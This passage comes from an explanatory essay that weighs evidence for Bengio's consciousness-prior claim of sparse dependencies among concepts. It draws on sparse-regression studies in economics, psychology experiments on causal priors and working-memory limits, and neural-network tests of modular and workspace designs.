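$$\frac{(y - \beta_1 x_1 - \cdots - \beta_k x_k)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Multiplying out the square gives terms such as $y x_3$ and $x_3 x_7$, and no term contains more than two of these variables. So a regression with 138 predictors needs only factors with two variables each. Some of the predictors in the court and murder data are products of simpler quantities, which makes the factors somewhat larger, but using more predictors does not in itself increase the number of variables per factor. The dense results do contradict the idea that a few strong factors are enough. They support a picture with many weak links, which a list of strong rules would miss.

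### Two replies

Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, argued that the method itself leads to dense results. Including a predictor with a coefficient very close to zero gives almost the same predictions as leaving it out. The two cases are therefore hard to distinguish, and the model includes many predictors that have almost no effect.

Fava and Lopes reran the analysis on five of the six datasets after adding two columns of random numbers to each, which a good method should exclude. In the murder data, the random columns entered the model 2% and 4% of the time, and in the data on industrial production and court rulings, between 12% and 21%. But the figures were about 55% for countries' economic growth, and 71% and 48% for share returns. So in those two datasets, a high rate of inclusion is weak evidence that a predictor matters. They tried only one pair of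 random columns per dataset, so the exact numbers could be partly luck.

Fava and Lopes also replaced the normal distribution of the non-zero coefficients with one that makes large values more likely. In the court data, the number of predictors that entered the model more than half the time fell from 106 to 30 out of 138. In the industrial production data, only seven of 130 entered that often. The number of predictors that matter therefore depends on how large an effect must be to count. But Fava and Lopes did not test whether the sparser version predicts new data better, and they say that their results do not contradict the original conclusion. They agree that economists should not assume sparsity without evidence.

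The other reply, which is more damaging to the case for sparsity, concerns the choice of variables. Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, studied regressions that estimate the effect of one variable on another while controlling for many more. Researchers can code the same controls in different ways. To control for occupation, for example, they usually give each occupation its own yes/no variable, except for one that serves as the baseline. Ordinary regression gives the same estimate whichever occupation is the baseline, but methods that assume sparsity do not. In a study of Black workers' jobs in the American South, apparently harmless choices of this kind moved the estimate by more than three standard errors, which is more than statistical noise normally would.

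In their example, all that matters is whether a worker is at least 40. With the variable "40 or older", one coefficient is enough. If the workers are between 20 and 59 and each year of age has its own variable, with 20 as the baseline, 20 coefficients must be non-zero. Kolesár and colleagues also considered a description in which a single variable matters and mixed the variables at random. They calculated that with 50 or more variables, the probability that the new description is even approximately sparse is on the order of one in $10^{21}$ or less.

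This calculation partly helps Bengio. If ordinary words gave a sparse description of the world, that would be very unlikely to happen by chance, and it would be an important fact about words. But the calculation gives no reason to think that ordinary words do describe the world sparsely.

Kolesár and colleagues then tested for sparsity by comparing sparse methods with ordinary regression. At least one test rejected sparsity for six of the seven outcomes. For five of those, at least one test rejected it under every description of the controls they tried. The tests check for enough sparsity to make estimates of causal effects reliable, which is more than good prediction requires.

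One of the outcomes was the murder rate, from the same data on abortion and crime in which Giannone and colleagues found their only sparse result. The test found no evidence against sparsity when predicting the murder rate from the controls, but rejected it when predicting the abortion rate from them. Whether a dataset looks sparse can therefore depend on which variable is being predicted. Bengio's hypothesis is about the joint distribution, so it requires strong, simple relations among all the variables.

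A sparse model can also perform well for reasons other than sparsity in the world. *Combining Shrinkage and Sparsity in Conjugate Vector Autoregressive Models* (2020) reports that studies of the standard US macroeconomic data find mixed evidence for sparsity, but that adding sparsity to a model that already shrinks its coefficients can still improve forecasts.

### Would better concepts be sparse?

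Bengio could reply that the economists used the wrong variables. This reply can't be refuted if it allows any variable, because we can always define one as the weighted sum that a linear model computes, and the outcome then depends on that variable alone. Giannone and colleagues therefore argue that sparsity is a meaningful question only for variables chosen in advance, without using the outcome.

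A better version of the reply is that the datasets leave out the concept that links the predictors. Suppose that only flu determines whether a patient stays at home tomorrow. Someone who knows only the five symptoms needs all of them to make the best prediction, even though the graph that includes flu has just six links. Similarly, the 130 economic indicators include many measures of output, orders and employment, all of which may be signs of a recession. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that a dense model would also fit data in which a few common causes drive everything. Dense regressions are therefore compatible with a sparse graph with hidden concepts.

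This defence is reasonable, but it has to be tested in each case. People can already name unemployment, the number of police officers and the religion of a judge, so these are high-level variables in Bengio's sense. Introducing "recession" helps only if, once we know whether there is a recession, the indicators add little to our predictions of next month's output. One could test this by constructing a measure of recession from half of the data and applying it unchanged to the other half. If the indicators still improve the predictions substantially, the new concept has not made the graph sparse.

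Researchers' choice of problems also biases the evidence. Economists assemble long lists of predictors where they have no simple rule, so their datasets probably make the world look denser than it is. Examples taken from ordinary sentences have the opposite bias and make it look sparser. Simon raised a version of this problem at the end of his paper, suggesting that if complex systems without a hierarchy exist, people may largely fail to observe or understand them.

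### What could prove it wrong?

To test the claim about the world, researchers would have to either fix the concepts in advance, as in the earlier proposal to use doctors' records, or let a learner invent them on separate data. If a learner invents them, researchers would also have to limit how complicated each concept can be, so that the dependencies can't all be hidden inside a single variable.

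Given what happened with murder and abortion rates, they would also have to predict every variable from the others. And they would have to decide in advance what counts as success. For example, they might require a model whose factors each contain at most four concepts to achieve 95% of the reduction in uncertainty that the best unrestricted model achieves on new data. The 95% threshold is arbitrary, but any threshold is better than "a very rough approximation" because the results could fall short of it.

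A sparse model might also predict best simply because there is too little data to estimate the weak links. Suppose that 100 independent predictors each have a correlation of 0.05 with an outcome. Together they explain 25% of its variance. But with 90 observations, as in the data on countries, a correlation has to exceed about 0.2 to stand out from chance, so each predictor will probably go unnoticed. If the sparse model's advantage disappears as the data grow, it was due to the small sample rather than to sparse dependencies in the world.

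Finally, a test should measure arity separately from the number and strength of the links. Elad Schneidman, William Bialek and colleagues did this in 2006 for small groups of nerve cells in the retina. They compared the cells' joint activity with a model that used only pairwise factors, and found that pairs accounted for about 90% of the structure in the correlations. As in the earlier retinal example, the model needed many weak correlations at once. If concepts behaved like this, small factors would be enough, as Bengio claims, but most of them would be weaker than he claims.

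## Do people reason with sparse dependencies?

Even if the world is densely connected, people might think about it using rules that each involve only a few variables. This could mean that people can hold only a few variables in mind at once, that they expect an effect to have a few strong causes, or that their lasting knowledge of a subject contains few links. Psychologists have studied all three claims, and none implies the others. A doctor who can think about only four symptoms at a time might still know how hundreds of symptoms are related, and might expect most diseases to have many weak causes.

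### How many variables fit into one thought?

*How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) tested how many variables people can relate in a single step. Participants saw graphs of invented data on everyday topics and were asked to choose the description that matched each graph. A graph might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for chocolate cake than for carrot cake. This is a two-way interaction, because the effect of freshness depends on the flavour. In a three-way interaction, flavour's influence on this preference depends in turn on a third variable, such as whether the cake has icing.

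Interactions suit this purpose because people can't easily split them into smaller problems. Someone who ignores the icing will misread the graph, however carefully she studies the rest. If each variable has two values, a two-way interaction requires comparing four combinations, and a five-way interaction requires comparing 32.

The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading such data. Their accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on a five-way interaction they did no better than chance. According to a University of Queensland news release (2005), their confidence also dropped as the interactions became more complex. Halford and colleagues concluded that a structure with four variables is at the limit of what people can process.

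In a factor graph, the outcome counts as a variable too. The staircase lamp from the earlier example is a two-way interaction between the switches, so its factor has three variables, and a four-way interaction needs a factor with five. The result agrees well with Goyal and Bengio's expectation that factors need few variables. It is also the kind of evidence a claim about minds needs, because the task required a many-way dependency and trained people failed to use it. But they had to grasp an unfamiliar relation from a single graph, so we don't know what they could have learned with months of practice or worked out with pencil and paper.

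Research on working memory, which holds information while someone uses it, has produced a similar number. The psychologist Nelson Cowan, in *The Magical Mystery Four* (2010), put the limit of a central memory store at three to five meaningful items for young adults. However, an item is not the same as a variable. The letters "BBC" make one item for someone who knows the broadcaster and three for someone who doesn't. People can think about more than four variables by grouping them into larger units, much as a database can represent a fact with many arguments as a single new object.

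Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, argues that the limit applies to temporary connections between items, such as which word stood where in a list. His participants made more errors as the lists grew longer, but they mostly confused the right word with others from the same list and very rarely chose a word that had not been in it. So they remembered which words they had seen but not where each belonged. If he is right, working memory limits people's ability to keep relations apart, which is closer to a limit on factors than a limit on the number of items would be. The size of the limit is also disputed. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared Cowan's model with one by Juan Pascual-Leone that allows seven units.

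None of these limits prevents people from having many direct links between concepts, because they can consult many small rules one after another.

### Few causes or strong causes?

Nine years before Bengio's first paper, Lu, Yuille and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Generic Priors for Causal Learning*, proposed that people expect causes to be "sparse and strong", which closely resembles his pairing of few variables with strong factors. They studied the simplest case, in which a candidate cause C, such as a new protein, may or may not switch on a gene. Everything else that might switch it on counts as a single background cause, which is always present. If the background succeeds with probability $w_0$, the candidate with probability $w_1$, and the two work independently, then the probability of the effect when C is present is

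$$P(\text{effect} \mid C) = w_0 + w_1 - w_0 w_1$$

The sparse-and-strong prior describes what people expect $w_0$ and $w_1$ to be before they see any data:

$$P(w_0, w_1) \propto e^{-\alpha w_0 - \alpha(1 - w_1)} + e^{-\alpha(1 - w_0) - \alpha w_1}$$

The first term is largest when the background never produces the effect and the candidate always does, and the second is largest when the reverse is true. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how firmly people hold this expectation. At $\alpha = 0$, all values are equally likely. At $\alpha = 5$, the value Lu and colleagues used, each of these two cases is about 74 times as probable as the case in which both causes always produce the effect.

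"Sparse" here means that an effect has few causes, whereas Bengio uses it to mean that a factor has few variables. Independent causes of the same effect, such as rain and a sprinkler that can both wet the lawn, belong in one factor with that effect, so an effect with fewer causes needs a smaller factor. But the prior doesn't limit how many effects a cause can have.

Suppose a gene is on in 12 of 16 DNA strands without a protein and in all 16 with it. The protein seems to have turned the gene on in every strand where it would otherwise have been off, so a simple estimate of the protein's strength is 100%. Someone with the sparse-and-strong prior would give a lower figure, because background causes already explain most of the data and she doesn't expect two strong causes. Now suppose the gene is on in 4 of 16 strands without the protein and in none with it. The protein seems to have turned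 the gene off in all 4, so the simple estimate is again 100%. Here the background and the protein don't compete as explanations, because something has to turn the gene on before the protein can prevent it. Lu and colleagues therefore used a different prior for preventive causes, under which the background is likely to be strong and the candidate cause is likely to work either always or never. They predicted that people would rate the preventive cause as stronger than the matching cause that turns the gene on.

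Lu and colleagues showed 74 students pictures of DNA strands and asked questions such as how many of 100 strands with the gene off would be switched on by the protein. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the average answers, but a model with a uniform prior did equally well on this measure and had slightly smaller errors. The evidence for the sparse-and-strong prior came from comparing preventive and productive causes. The students gave preventive causes higher ratings, and the predicted and observed differences had a correlation of 0.80, whereas the uniform prior predicts no difference. Another predicted difference, which favoured weak productive causes over weak preventive ones, did not reliably appear. Lu and colleagues had chosen $\alpha$ using other data, so they did not fit the model to these answers.

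Lu and colleagues also tested whether people have such expectations before seeing any data. A further 115 students read about a protein that might cause or prevent the expression of a gene, and estimated how many of 100 strands would express the gene before exposure to the protein. The average estimate was 25 for a possible cause and 44 for a possible preventer, as the model predicts. Lu and colleagues acknowledge another explanation: people expect scientists to look for ways to prevent something only if it already happens. They consider this consistent with their prior, but the estimates could also reflect a belief about scientists.

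They concede that large numbers of weak causes may describe the world better than a few strong ones. They think people notice strong causes most easily and can keep track of only a few, so experience reinforces the expectation of a few strong causes whatever the world is like. If so, people's expectations are weak evidence about whether real dependencies are sparse.

#### Asking people what they expect

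Yeung and Griffiths (2015), in *Identifying expectations about the strength of causal relationships*, tried to measure the prior without assuming its shape, whereas Lu and colleagues assumed a shape and checked its predictions. They used iterated learning, in which a participant's answers determine the data she sees next. For example, she might see 16 strands without the protein and 16 with it, then estimate the strength of both causes. A computer generates new samples as if her estimates were true, shows them to her a few trials later, and asks her to estimate the strengths again.

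Her expectations affect each answer a little, because 32 strands leave room for doubt. Over many rounds, these small effects accumulate and the influence of the first samples fades. More precisely, suppose that she chooses a hypothesis $h$ about the two strengths with probability

$$P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

where $d$ is the data, and that the computer draws the next data from $P(d \mid h)$. The distribution of her answers then converges to $P(h)$, her prior, whatever data she saw first. The method depends on people answering in this way, and on different participants having roughly the same prior, since the researchers pool their answers.

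Yeung and Griffiths recruited 432 participants and gave each four series of 12 rounds. The series started from worlds in which each cause had a strength of 30% or 70%. By the last round, the average estimate of the candidate cause's strength was about 80%, whatever the starting strengths. Participants expected the candidate to be strong whether or not the background was strong. They also favoured worlds in which each cause either always works or never does, including the one in which both always work. That world is very unlikely under the sparse-and-strong prior.

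So the evidence supported the expectation that causes are strong, but not that they are few. To check this, Yeung and Griffiths asked another 432 people to judge 810 patterns of data, spread evenly over the plausible patterns. They used different priors to predict the average answers. In the table, the typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and average answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

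| Prior | Correlation for productive causes | Correlation for preventive causes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.88 | 0.87 | 16.7 |
| Sparse and strong | 0.67 | 0.87 | 21.6 |
| Measured by iterated learning | 0.90 | 0.91 | 13.5 |

The sparse-and-strong prior did worse than assuming nothing. It performed best with $\alpha = 0.5$. At that value, the most probable worlds under the prior are only about 13% more probable than one in which both causes always work. Lu and colleagues had obtained a much better fit, but their experiment covered only four patterns of data in each direction, at two sample sizes.

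A third experiment repeated the measurement with 360 people and four new stories, about machines that detect a special kind of pencil lead, side effects of allergy medicines, music that makes dogs wag their tails, and psychics who make molecules emit light. In every story, participants expected the candidate cause to be strong and allowed that both causes might be. They expected the machines to behave most predictably and the psychics least. The priors from the stories about dogs and psychics predicted judgements about genes better than the prior from the gene story did. The method therefore seems to capture the general shape of people's expectations more reliably than the details of any one topic.

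The estimates for the background had not settled by the last round. This particularly weakens the evidence on the "sparse" half of the hypothesis, which is about how the two strengths are related and so needs a good measurement of both. In the productive condition, the background estimates averaged 40% in the series that had started low and 59% in those that had started high. Yeung and Griffiths calculated that they would take about 30 rounds to settle, which would be too tiring for participants. But the finding that the sparse-and-strong prior did poorly against the uniform one does not depend on these estimates.

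A more serious limitation is that each trial had only one candidate cause. People may expect a protein to be strong because a researcher chose to test it, and still expect most things to have no effect on a gene. A proper test of whether people expect few causes needs several candidates. According to *Causal competition based on generic priors* (2016), the sparse-and-strong prior then predicts competition: people should underestimate a moderately strong cause when a stronger one is present in the same setting, even if the two occur independently. Powell, Merrick and colleagues reported this kind of competition in *Generic priors yield competition between independently-occurring causes* (2013). Their result supports the sparse half of the prior, though people might also underestimate the weaker cause simply because the stronger one takes up their attention.

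### Does a sparse graph describe what people know?

Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2016), in *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation*, asked whether a preference for few links could explain how people organise knowledge they have built up over years, such as what they know about animals. Earlier work by Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum had given the learner a list of possible forms to choose from, including trees, rings and chains. Lake and colleagues noticed that all these forms have few links, so they dropped the list and kept only the preference for sparsity.

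Each object is a node in their graph, and linked objects tend to share features. For a feature $f$, such as "has lungs", let $f_i$ be its value for object $i$, and let $s_{ij}$ be the strength of the link between objects $i$ and $j$, which is zero if there is none. Apart from a term that keeps the values from drifting, the probability of the feature is

$$P(f \mid S) \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2\Big)$$

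where $S$ is the graph. A feature is therefore improbable if strongly linked objects differ in it. The learner looks for the graph with the highest score:

$$\sum_k \log P(f^{(k)} \mid S) - \beta \times (\text{number of links})$$

Lake and colleagues usually set $\beta = 6$, so an extra link is worth including only if it makes the data at least $e^6$ (about 400) times as probable.

The learner can also add hidden nodes that represent groups. Linking every pair among ten similar birds would take 45 links, but linking each bird to a shared node takes only ten, much as adding "flu" removed the links between symptoms. Unlike the graphs Bengio describes, this one has objects as nodes, so its variables are statements such as "dolphins have this property" and "seals have this property". Each term in the formula contains only two of these variables, so low arity is built in, and the data can determine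 only the number and strength of the links.

Given 102 features of 33 animals, the method found a mostly tree-shaped graph with branches for insects, fish, birds and mammals. The graph also linked aquatic mammals to fish and penguins, which a strict tree could not do. Ratings of how similar 14 colours look produced a ring like Newton's colour circle, and the votes of 13 US Supreme Court justices produced a rough line from liberal to conservative. For two larger datasets, 98 senators and 200 common objects, Lake and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 18 to make the graphs easier to interpret, so the small number of links in those graphs partly reflects that choice.

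A few links in these graphs can summarise the data. Lake and colleagues tested whether the graphs also describe how people think by using them to predict how people reason about new properties. In a study from 1990, participants had ranked the strength of arguments, such as one that horses need the vitamin biotin to make haemoglobin because cows and chimps do. The researchers took all the ways a new property could be distributed among the animals, weighted them by their probability under the graph, and kept those in which cows and chimps have it. The predicted strength of the argument is the weighted share of these in which horses have it too. Another set of arguments was about artefacts found beneath American cities.

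For mammals, the predictions correlated with people's rankings at 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the conclusion and on $\beta$. For cities, the correlation was 0.51 to 0.71. Lake and colleagues compared the sparse graph with a tree, a two-dimensional map and the raw covariances, which measure how strongly each pair of objects is related, with no preference for sparsity. For mammals, the sparse graph did about as well as the tree, and both did better than the raw covariances. For cities, the sparse graph did much better than the tree but somewhat worse than the map, and the raw covariances did particularly well.

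A general preference for sparse graphs works reasonably well for both mammals and cities, whereas the tree suits only mammals and the map suits cities best. But this is weak evidence that people's knowledge is sparse. For cities, the model without sparsity predicted people's reasoning well, perhaps because its table came from maps that people had drawn. For mammals, a much weaker penalty, $\beta = 1$, gave correlations of 0.94 and 0.87 on the two sets of arguments, compared with 0.89 and 0.91 for $\beta = 8$. The weaker penalty produced a graph that was hard to interpret, while the stronger one produced a clear tree. If such different graphs predict people's answers about equally well, we can't tell from the answers which of them, if either, matches how people represent what they know.

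### Small models for the question at hand

People may also know about many dependencies and ignore most of them at any moment. The philosopher Thomas Icard and the cognitive scientist Noah Goodman studied when this is rational in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem* (2015). They assumed that a person has a large causal model of the world and answers each question with a small part of it. The best part is the one that best balances accurate predictions against the effort of computing them.

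Which causes someone can safely ignore depends on the question. Suppose 10% of the people in a town have flu, which causes a fever in 90% of cases, and other causes together give 15% of people a fever, independently of flu. The probability that someone with flu has a fever is 91.5%, and ignoring the other causes gives 90%. But the probability that someone with a fever has flu is about 40%, and ignoring the other causes gives 100%.

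In 2010, Philip Fernbach and other psychologists reported that people make roughly this distinction. They tend to neglect alternative causes when they predict an effect from a cause, but not when they reason from the effect back to the cause. Icard and Goodman's approach accounts for some of these findings. People probably know about the causes they neglect, since that knowledge affects their answers when they reason from the effect. A study of only their predictions could therefore have concluded that their knowledge was sparser than it is.

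Studies of planning give similar results. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2022), Mark Ho, David Abel and colleagues asked people to navigate on-screen mazes and then report how aware they had been of each obstacle. In their theory, a planner uses a simplified maze that includes only some of the obstacles. The value of a simplification is the quality of the resulting plan in the real maze, minus a penalty for each obstacle included. People reported greater awareness of the obstacles the theory predicted they would include, and remembered them better. The theory identifies the best simplification but doesn't explain how people find it, since calculating the value of every simplification would take more effort than planning with the whole maze.

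A maze is a simple case because all the obstacles are visible. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), Lionel Wong, Katherine Collins and colleagues studied questions for which nobody has listed the relevant variables. They wrote short stories about sporting contests, some with unexpected details, and asked people to judge matters such as how strong an athlete was or who would win. In their computer model, a language model suggests which considerations matter in the story and writes a small probabilistic program that connects them. The program then calculates the answer. This combination matched people's judgements better than the same language model did alone, whether it answered directly or reasoned step by step first.

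In this design, the thought is a small graph built for the question at hand, and the knowledge behind it is stored in a neural network that can be arbitrarily dense. Bengio similarly suggests that people create factors when they need them. But his hypothesis describes a single joint distribution, and if people build a new graph for each question, the graphs may not fit together into one. One could test this by asking the same people about the same variables in several ways and checking whether any single distribution is compatible with all their answers. The experiments on alternative causes suggest that the answers will often require different distributions for different questions.

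### Can any belief bear on any other?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known argument that thinking is not local in this way. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he distinguished perception from what he called central systems, which decide what to believe and do. Perception uses only a limited range of information. For example, two lines of equal length can look unequal even to someone who has measured them. By contrast, Fodor called central systems "isotropic", meaning that any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other. He modeled them on science, where facts about plants could in principle support or undermine a theory about the stars, if somebody saw a connection.

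If he is right, we can't give each concept a short, fixed list of the concepts that matter to it. This is compatible with a sparse graph, which only limits direct links. In the chain of thirty concepts, each one carries some information about all the others. Fodor's own example can work the same way. In 2012, Fusa Miyake and colleagues found an unusual amount of radioactive carbon in the rings that Japanese cedars had formed in 774 and 775, and concluded that a burst of radiation from space had reached the Earth. The radiation produced the carbon in the atmosphere, the trees absorbed it, and each year's growth preserved it in a ring. Botany bears on astronomy here through a series of rules that each involve only a few concepts.

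This is a good reply to the claim that any belief may be relevant to any other. It is less successful against another property that Fodor ascribed to central systems, which he called "Quinean" after the philosopher W. V. Quine. How well the evidence supports a belief can depend on the whole system of beliefs, for example on how simple the system would be if we accepted the belief. A sparse graph only partly meets this point, as the score that Lake and colleagues use shows. The score gives every link the same penalty, so one can work out the penalty for an additional link without looking at the rest of the graph. But the benefit of a link depends on which others are present. Each time their program considers splitting or merging groups of objects, it has to estimate the links again, and for the largest datasets they had to make the search less thorough. So even if a system of beliefs is sparse,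 deciding how to revise it can take a lot of computation.

Fodor could also accept that people reason with small graphs and ask how they choose what to put in them. Nobody considered radioactive carbon relevant to cedars until scientists understood how it forms and decays. In the model of Wong and colleagues, a language model first chooses the relevant concepts, drawing on everything it has learned, and only the reasoning after that uses a small graph.

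## Do attention bottlenecks and modules improve neural networks?

Whether or not people think in small rules, engineers can build a similar limit into a neural network and test whether it helps. Bengio and his collaborators did so several times between 2019 and 2022. Some of their networks consist of modules that work mostly on their own, and others have an attention bottleneck, which lets only a few items through to later processing. Both these networks and the undivided ones they were compared with were small, and where the papers give training times, they are hours or days on a single graphics processor. So we can't tell from these results whether the same designs would improve the far larger models of 2026.

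If networks with attention bottlenecks and modules perform better, that is enough to support the prior as a design choice. It supports the prior as a claim about the world only if the improvement occurs because the rules of the task involve few concepts, and it could have several other causes.

### Modules that update only when needed

*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) is based on the idea that many things in the world affect one another only occasionally. Two balls, for example, move independently until they collide. A standard recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and carries along a hidden state, in which every part is connected to every other part. To represent six separate processes exactly, it would have to learn to set five sixths of these connections to zero.

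Their design divides the state into modules in advance. A typical network has six modules with 100 numbers each, and each module has its own rule for updating its numbers. Every time step has four stages:

1. Each module computes a query from its current state, a list of numbers that describes what input would be relevant to it. The network gives each part of the input a key, which describes that part, and a value, which carries its content. It also adds a blank input made of zeros.
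2. The network compares queries with keys. The modules that give the least weight to the blank input become active. Their number, such as four out of six, is fixed in advance.
3. Each active module reads its input and updates its state by its own rule. The other modules keep their states unchanged.
4. Each active module reads from all the modules, including the inactive ones, through a second attention mechanism.

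In both kinds of reading, module $j$ receives a weighted average of the values $v_i$ on offer:

$$\sum_i w_{ji}\, v_i, \qquad w_{ji} = \frac{e^{\,q_j \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_l e^{\,q_j \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $q_j$ is the module's query, $k_i$ is the key of item $i$, and $d$ is the length of these lists. Items whose keys match the query better get larger weights. The later paper *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2021) uses the same two attention mechanisms.

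Goyal and colleagues compare the modules to the factors in Bengio's graph and write that their paper "helps to validate the inductive bias of the consciousness prior". But their design fixes the number of active modules, which is sparse activation, and doesn't limit how many variables a rule involves. In the fourth stage, an active module can receive a mixture of the states of all the others, so its next state may depend on everything in the network. Goyal and colleagues mention restricting this stage too, but treat it as optional.

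### What the modules improved

In the first test, the network reads ten random digits followed by a long stretch of blanks, then must reproduce the digits. The training sequences had 50 blanks and the test sequences 200. With the longer gap, the modular networks still had an error of zero. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), the standard recurrent network of the time, had an error of 3.56, and a transformer had an error of 0.54.

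This task tests memory. The ten digits are random, so there are no dependencies between them. The modular design helps because an inactive module keeps its contents during the blanks, which would be useful however the remembered items were related.

Goyal and colleagues also tested the design with parts removed. Without communication between modules, the networks often failed even at the training length. With communication but without competition for input, they learned the task at the training length but had errors of 0.2 to 2.9 on the longer gap. The network with an error of 0.2 had only one module, so it had no other module to compete or communicate with. It differs from an LSTM mainly because it can attend to its own state, yet its error was about one eighteenth of the LSTM's. Much of the improvement on this task therefore did not require several modules, although competition was needed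 to reach zero error.

Several different numbers of active modules gave zero error. With nine modules in total, the error was zero when three, four or five were active, 0.15 with two and 0.24 with all nine. With 24 modules, it was zero when six, eight, 16 or 20 were active and 0.42 with 22. This range, from six to 20 on the same task, suggests that the best number does not reflect how many processes the task contains.

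In the second test, the networks read images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time. They trained on images of 14 × 14 pixels and then classified larger ones. The table gives the percentage they classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six modules, four active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| Six modules, five active | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
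| Six modules, all active | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
| LSTM with 600 units | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Transformer | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

The network with four active modules did best on the two larger sizes by a wide margin. But the network with five active modules did worse on those sizes than the one with all six, and no better than the transformer. If restricting the number of active modules caused the gain, using five of the six should have produced part of it. With only three runs per network, some of this irregularity may be due to chance.

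A test with a simulated running robot gives a cleaner comparison. Goyal and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert from images, then disturbed the robot's joints. Under normal conditions, all versions earned rewards of 5,300 to 5,500. After the disturbance, the LSTM earned about 2,500, a network with six modules all active earned 2,700, and a network with three of its six modules active earned 3,800. The last two networks differ only in the number of active modules, so the restriction did help in changed conditions here. However, they did not measure how the robot's joints depend on one another. They attribute robustness to noise to most modules staying dormant when the input is noisy, which also concerns activation rather than dependencies.

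They also replaced the LSTM with modules, leaving all other settings unchanged, in an agent that learned to play Atari video games by trial and error. The average score was higher in 35 of the 41 games they list and lower in five. In *Demon Attack* it rose from about 26,000 to 230,000, while in *Kangaroo* it fell from 13,000 to 1,800. A version without competition for input did worse than the full design but still outperformed the LSTM, so competition again explains only part of the gain.

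In a test on language, the networks learned to translate parliamentary speeches and news from English into German, and then had to translate talks. On a standard scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations, the modular network scored 23.7, the transformer 22.9 and the LSTM 21.3. When the networks also had to learn French, the modular network's German score rose to 24.2 and the LSTM's fell to 20.4. This is consistent with the idea that separate modules keep pieces of knowledge from interfering with each other, but it doesn't show how many concepts each piece involves.

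Even when a modular network performs well, one can't assume that each module represents one object, let alone one rule. Goyal and colleagues trained networks to predict the motion of four bouncing balls and tested them on six to eight. The modular networks predicted the motion better than LSTMs, and doubling the LSTM's size hardly changed the gap. To see what the modules were doing, the researchers gave each of six modules one horizontal strip of the image and allowed four to be active. Early in training, the active modules tended to be those whose strips contained balls, but this correlation weakened as the predictions improved. The researchers suggest that the network no longer needed constant input about the balls because their motion was predictable.

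### A workspace with a few slots

In the first design, modules exchange information in pairs. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) replaced these exchanges with a shared memory, modelled on the global workspace in the theories of consciousness that inspired Bengio. The "specialists" that use this memory can be recurrent modules or the positions in a transformer's input, such as the patches of an image.

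The workspace often has eight or fewer slots. At each step, every slot computes a query from its current contents, and the specialists supply keys and values. In the soft version, every specialist can contribute to a slot in proportion to how well it matches. In the hard version, only a fixed number of specialists, such as five, can write to the slots. A gate then decides how much of each slot's old content to keep. Finally, all the specialists read from the slots using the same kind of attention and update their states.

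Communicating through a few shared slots saves computation. If 100 specialists each attend to every specialist, the network makes 10,000 comparisons per step. With eight slots, it makes 800 comparisons to write to the slots and 800 to read from them. If the number of slots stays fixed, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of specialists instead of its square.

Goyal and colleagues attribute the limit on writing to an assumption about the joint distribution of high-level concepts, the same assumption Bengio uses to explain why a small workspace is enough. But they also present the workspace as a way to go beyond interactions between pairs of specialists. A slot can combine what many specialists have written, and each specialist then reads the combination, so its new state can depend jointly on many others in a single step. The workspace works like the extra variable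 that can replace a large factor in a graph. It has few connections, but its contents can be complicated, so a small workspace does not restrict a network to rules with few variables.

The workspace improved results in the experiments, though by very different amounts. When the task was to decide whether three clusters of points in an image form an equilateral triangle, transformers with a workspace learned faster and became more accurate than those without. The same was true for questions about images with six coloured shapes, such as which shape is closest to the red one. On that task, Goyal and colleagues also tried running the usual attention step twice in each layer, which allows interactions among more than two positions without a workspace, but this did clearly worse. Clearing the workspace at every layer slowed learning, so keeping its contents from one layer to the next helps.

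A harder task used videos in which objects move on a grid of 36 cells and sometimes cover one another. The network had to identify where a particular object ended up. A transformer with the soft workspace was right 71.3% of the time, one with the hard workspace 71.1%, and an ordinary transformer 70.8%. The reported margins of error overlap, so the workspace may not have helped at all. After preprocessing, each video was a sequence of only ten items and the workspace had eight slots, so the slots were hardly a bottleneck. The hard version let only five specialists write to the workspace, but it was not reliably better than the soft one.

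The most direct evidence about the bottleneck's size comes from an experiment with simulated bouncing balls, in which Goyal and colleagues added a workspace to an existing modular network and varied the number of slots. In the table, "separation" measures how well the network assigns different balls to different modules, where 1 is perfect.

| Slots in the workspace | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
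|---|---|---|
| No workspace, exchange in pairs | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

They interpret the decline at ten slots as support for a limited channel. The table does show that workspace size matters a great deal, but a network with ten slots could match one with eight by leaving two unused. That it did so much worse suggests that training failed to find the good solution. If so, the smaller workspace helps optimisation, which could be just as useful in a world with dense dependencies. The balls were the same in every row, so the table can't show whether the best number of slots depends on how many things interact.

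### Planning with eight of 64 objects

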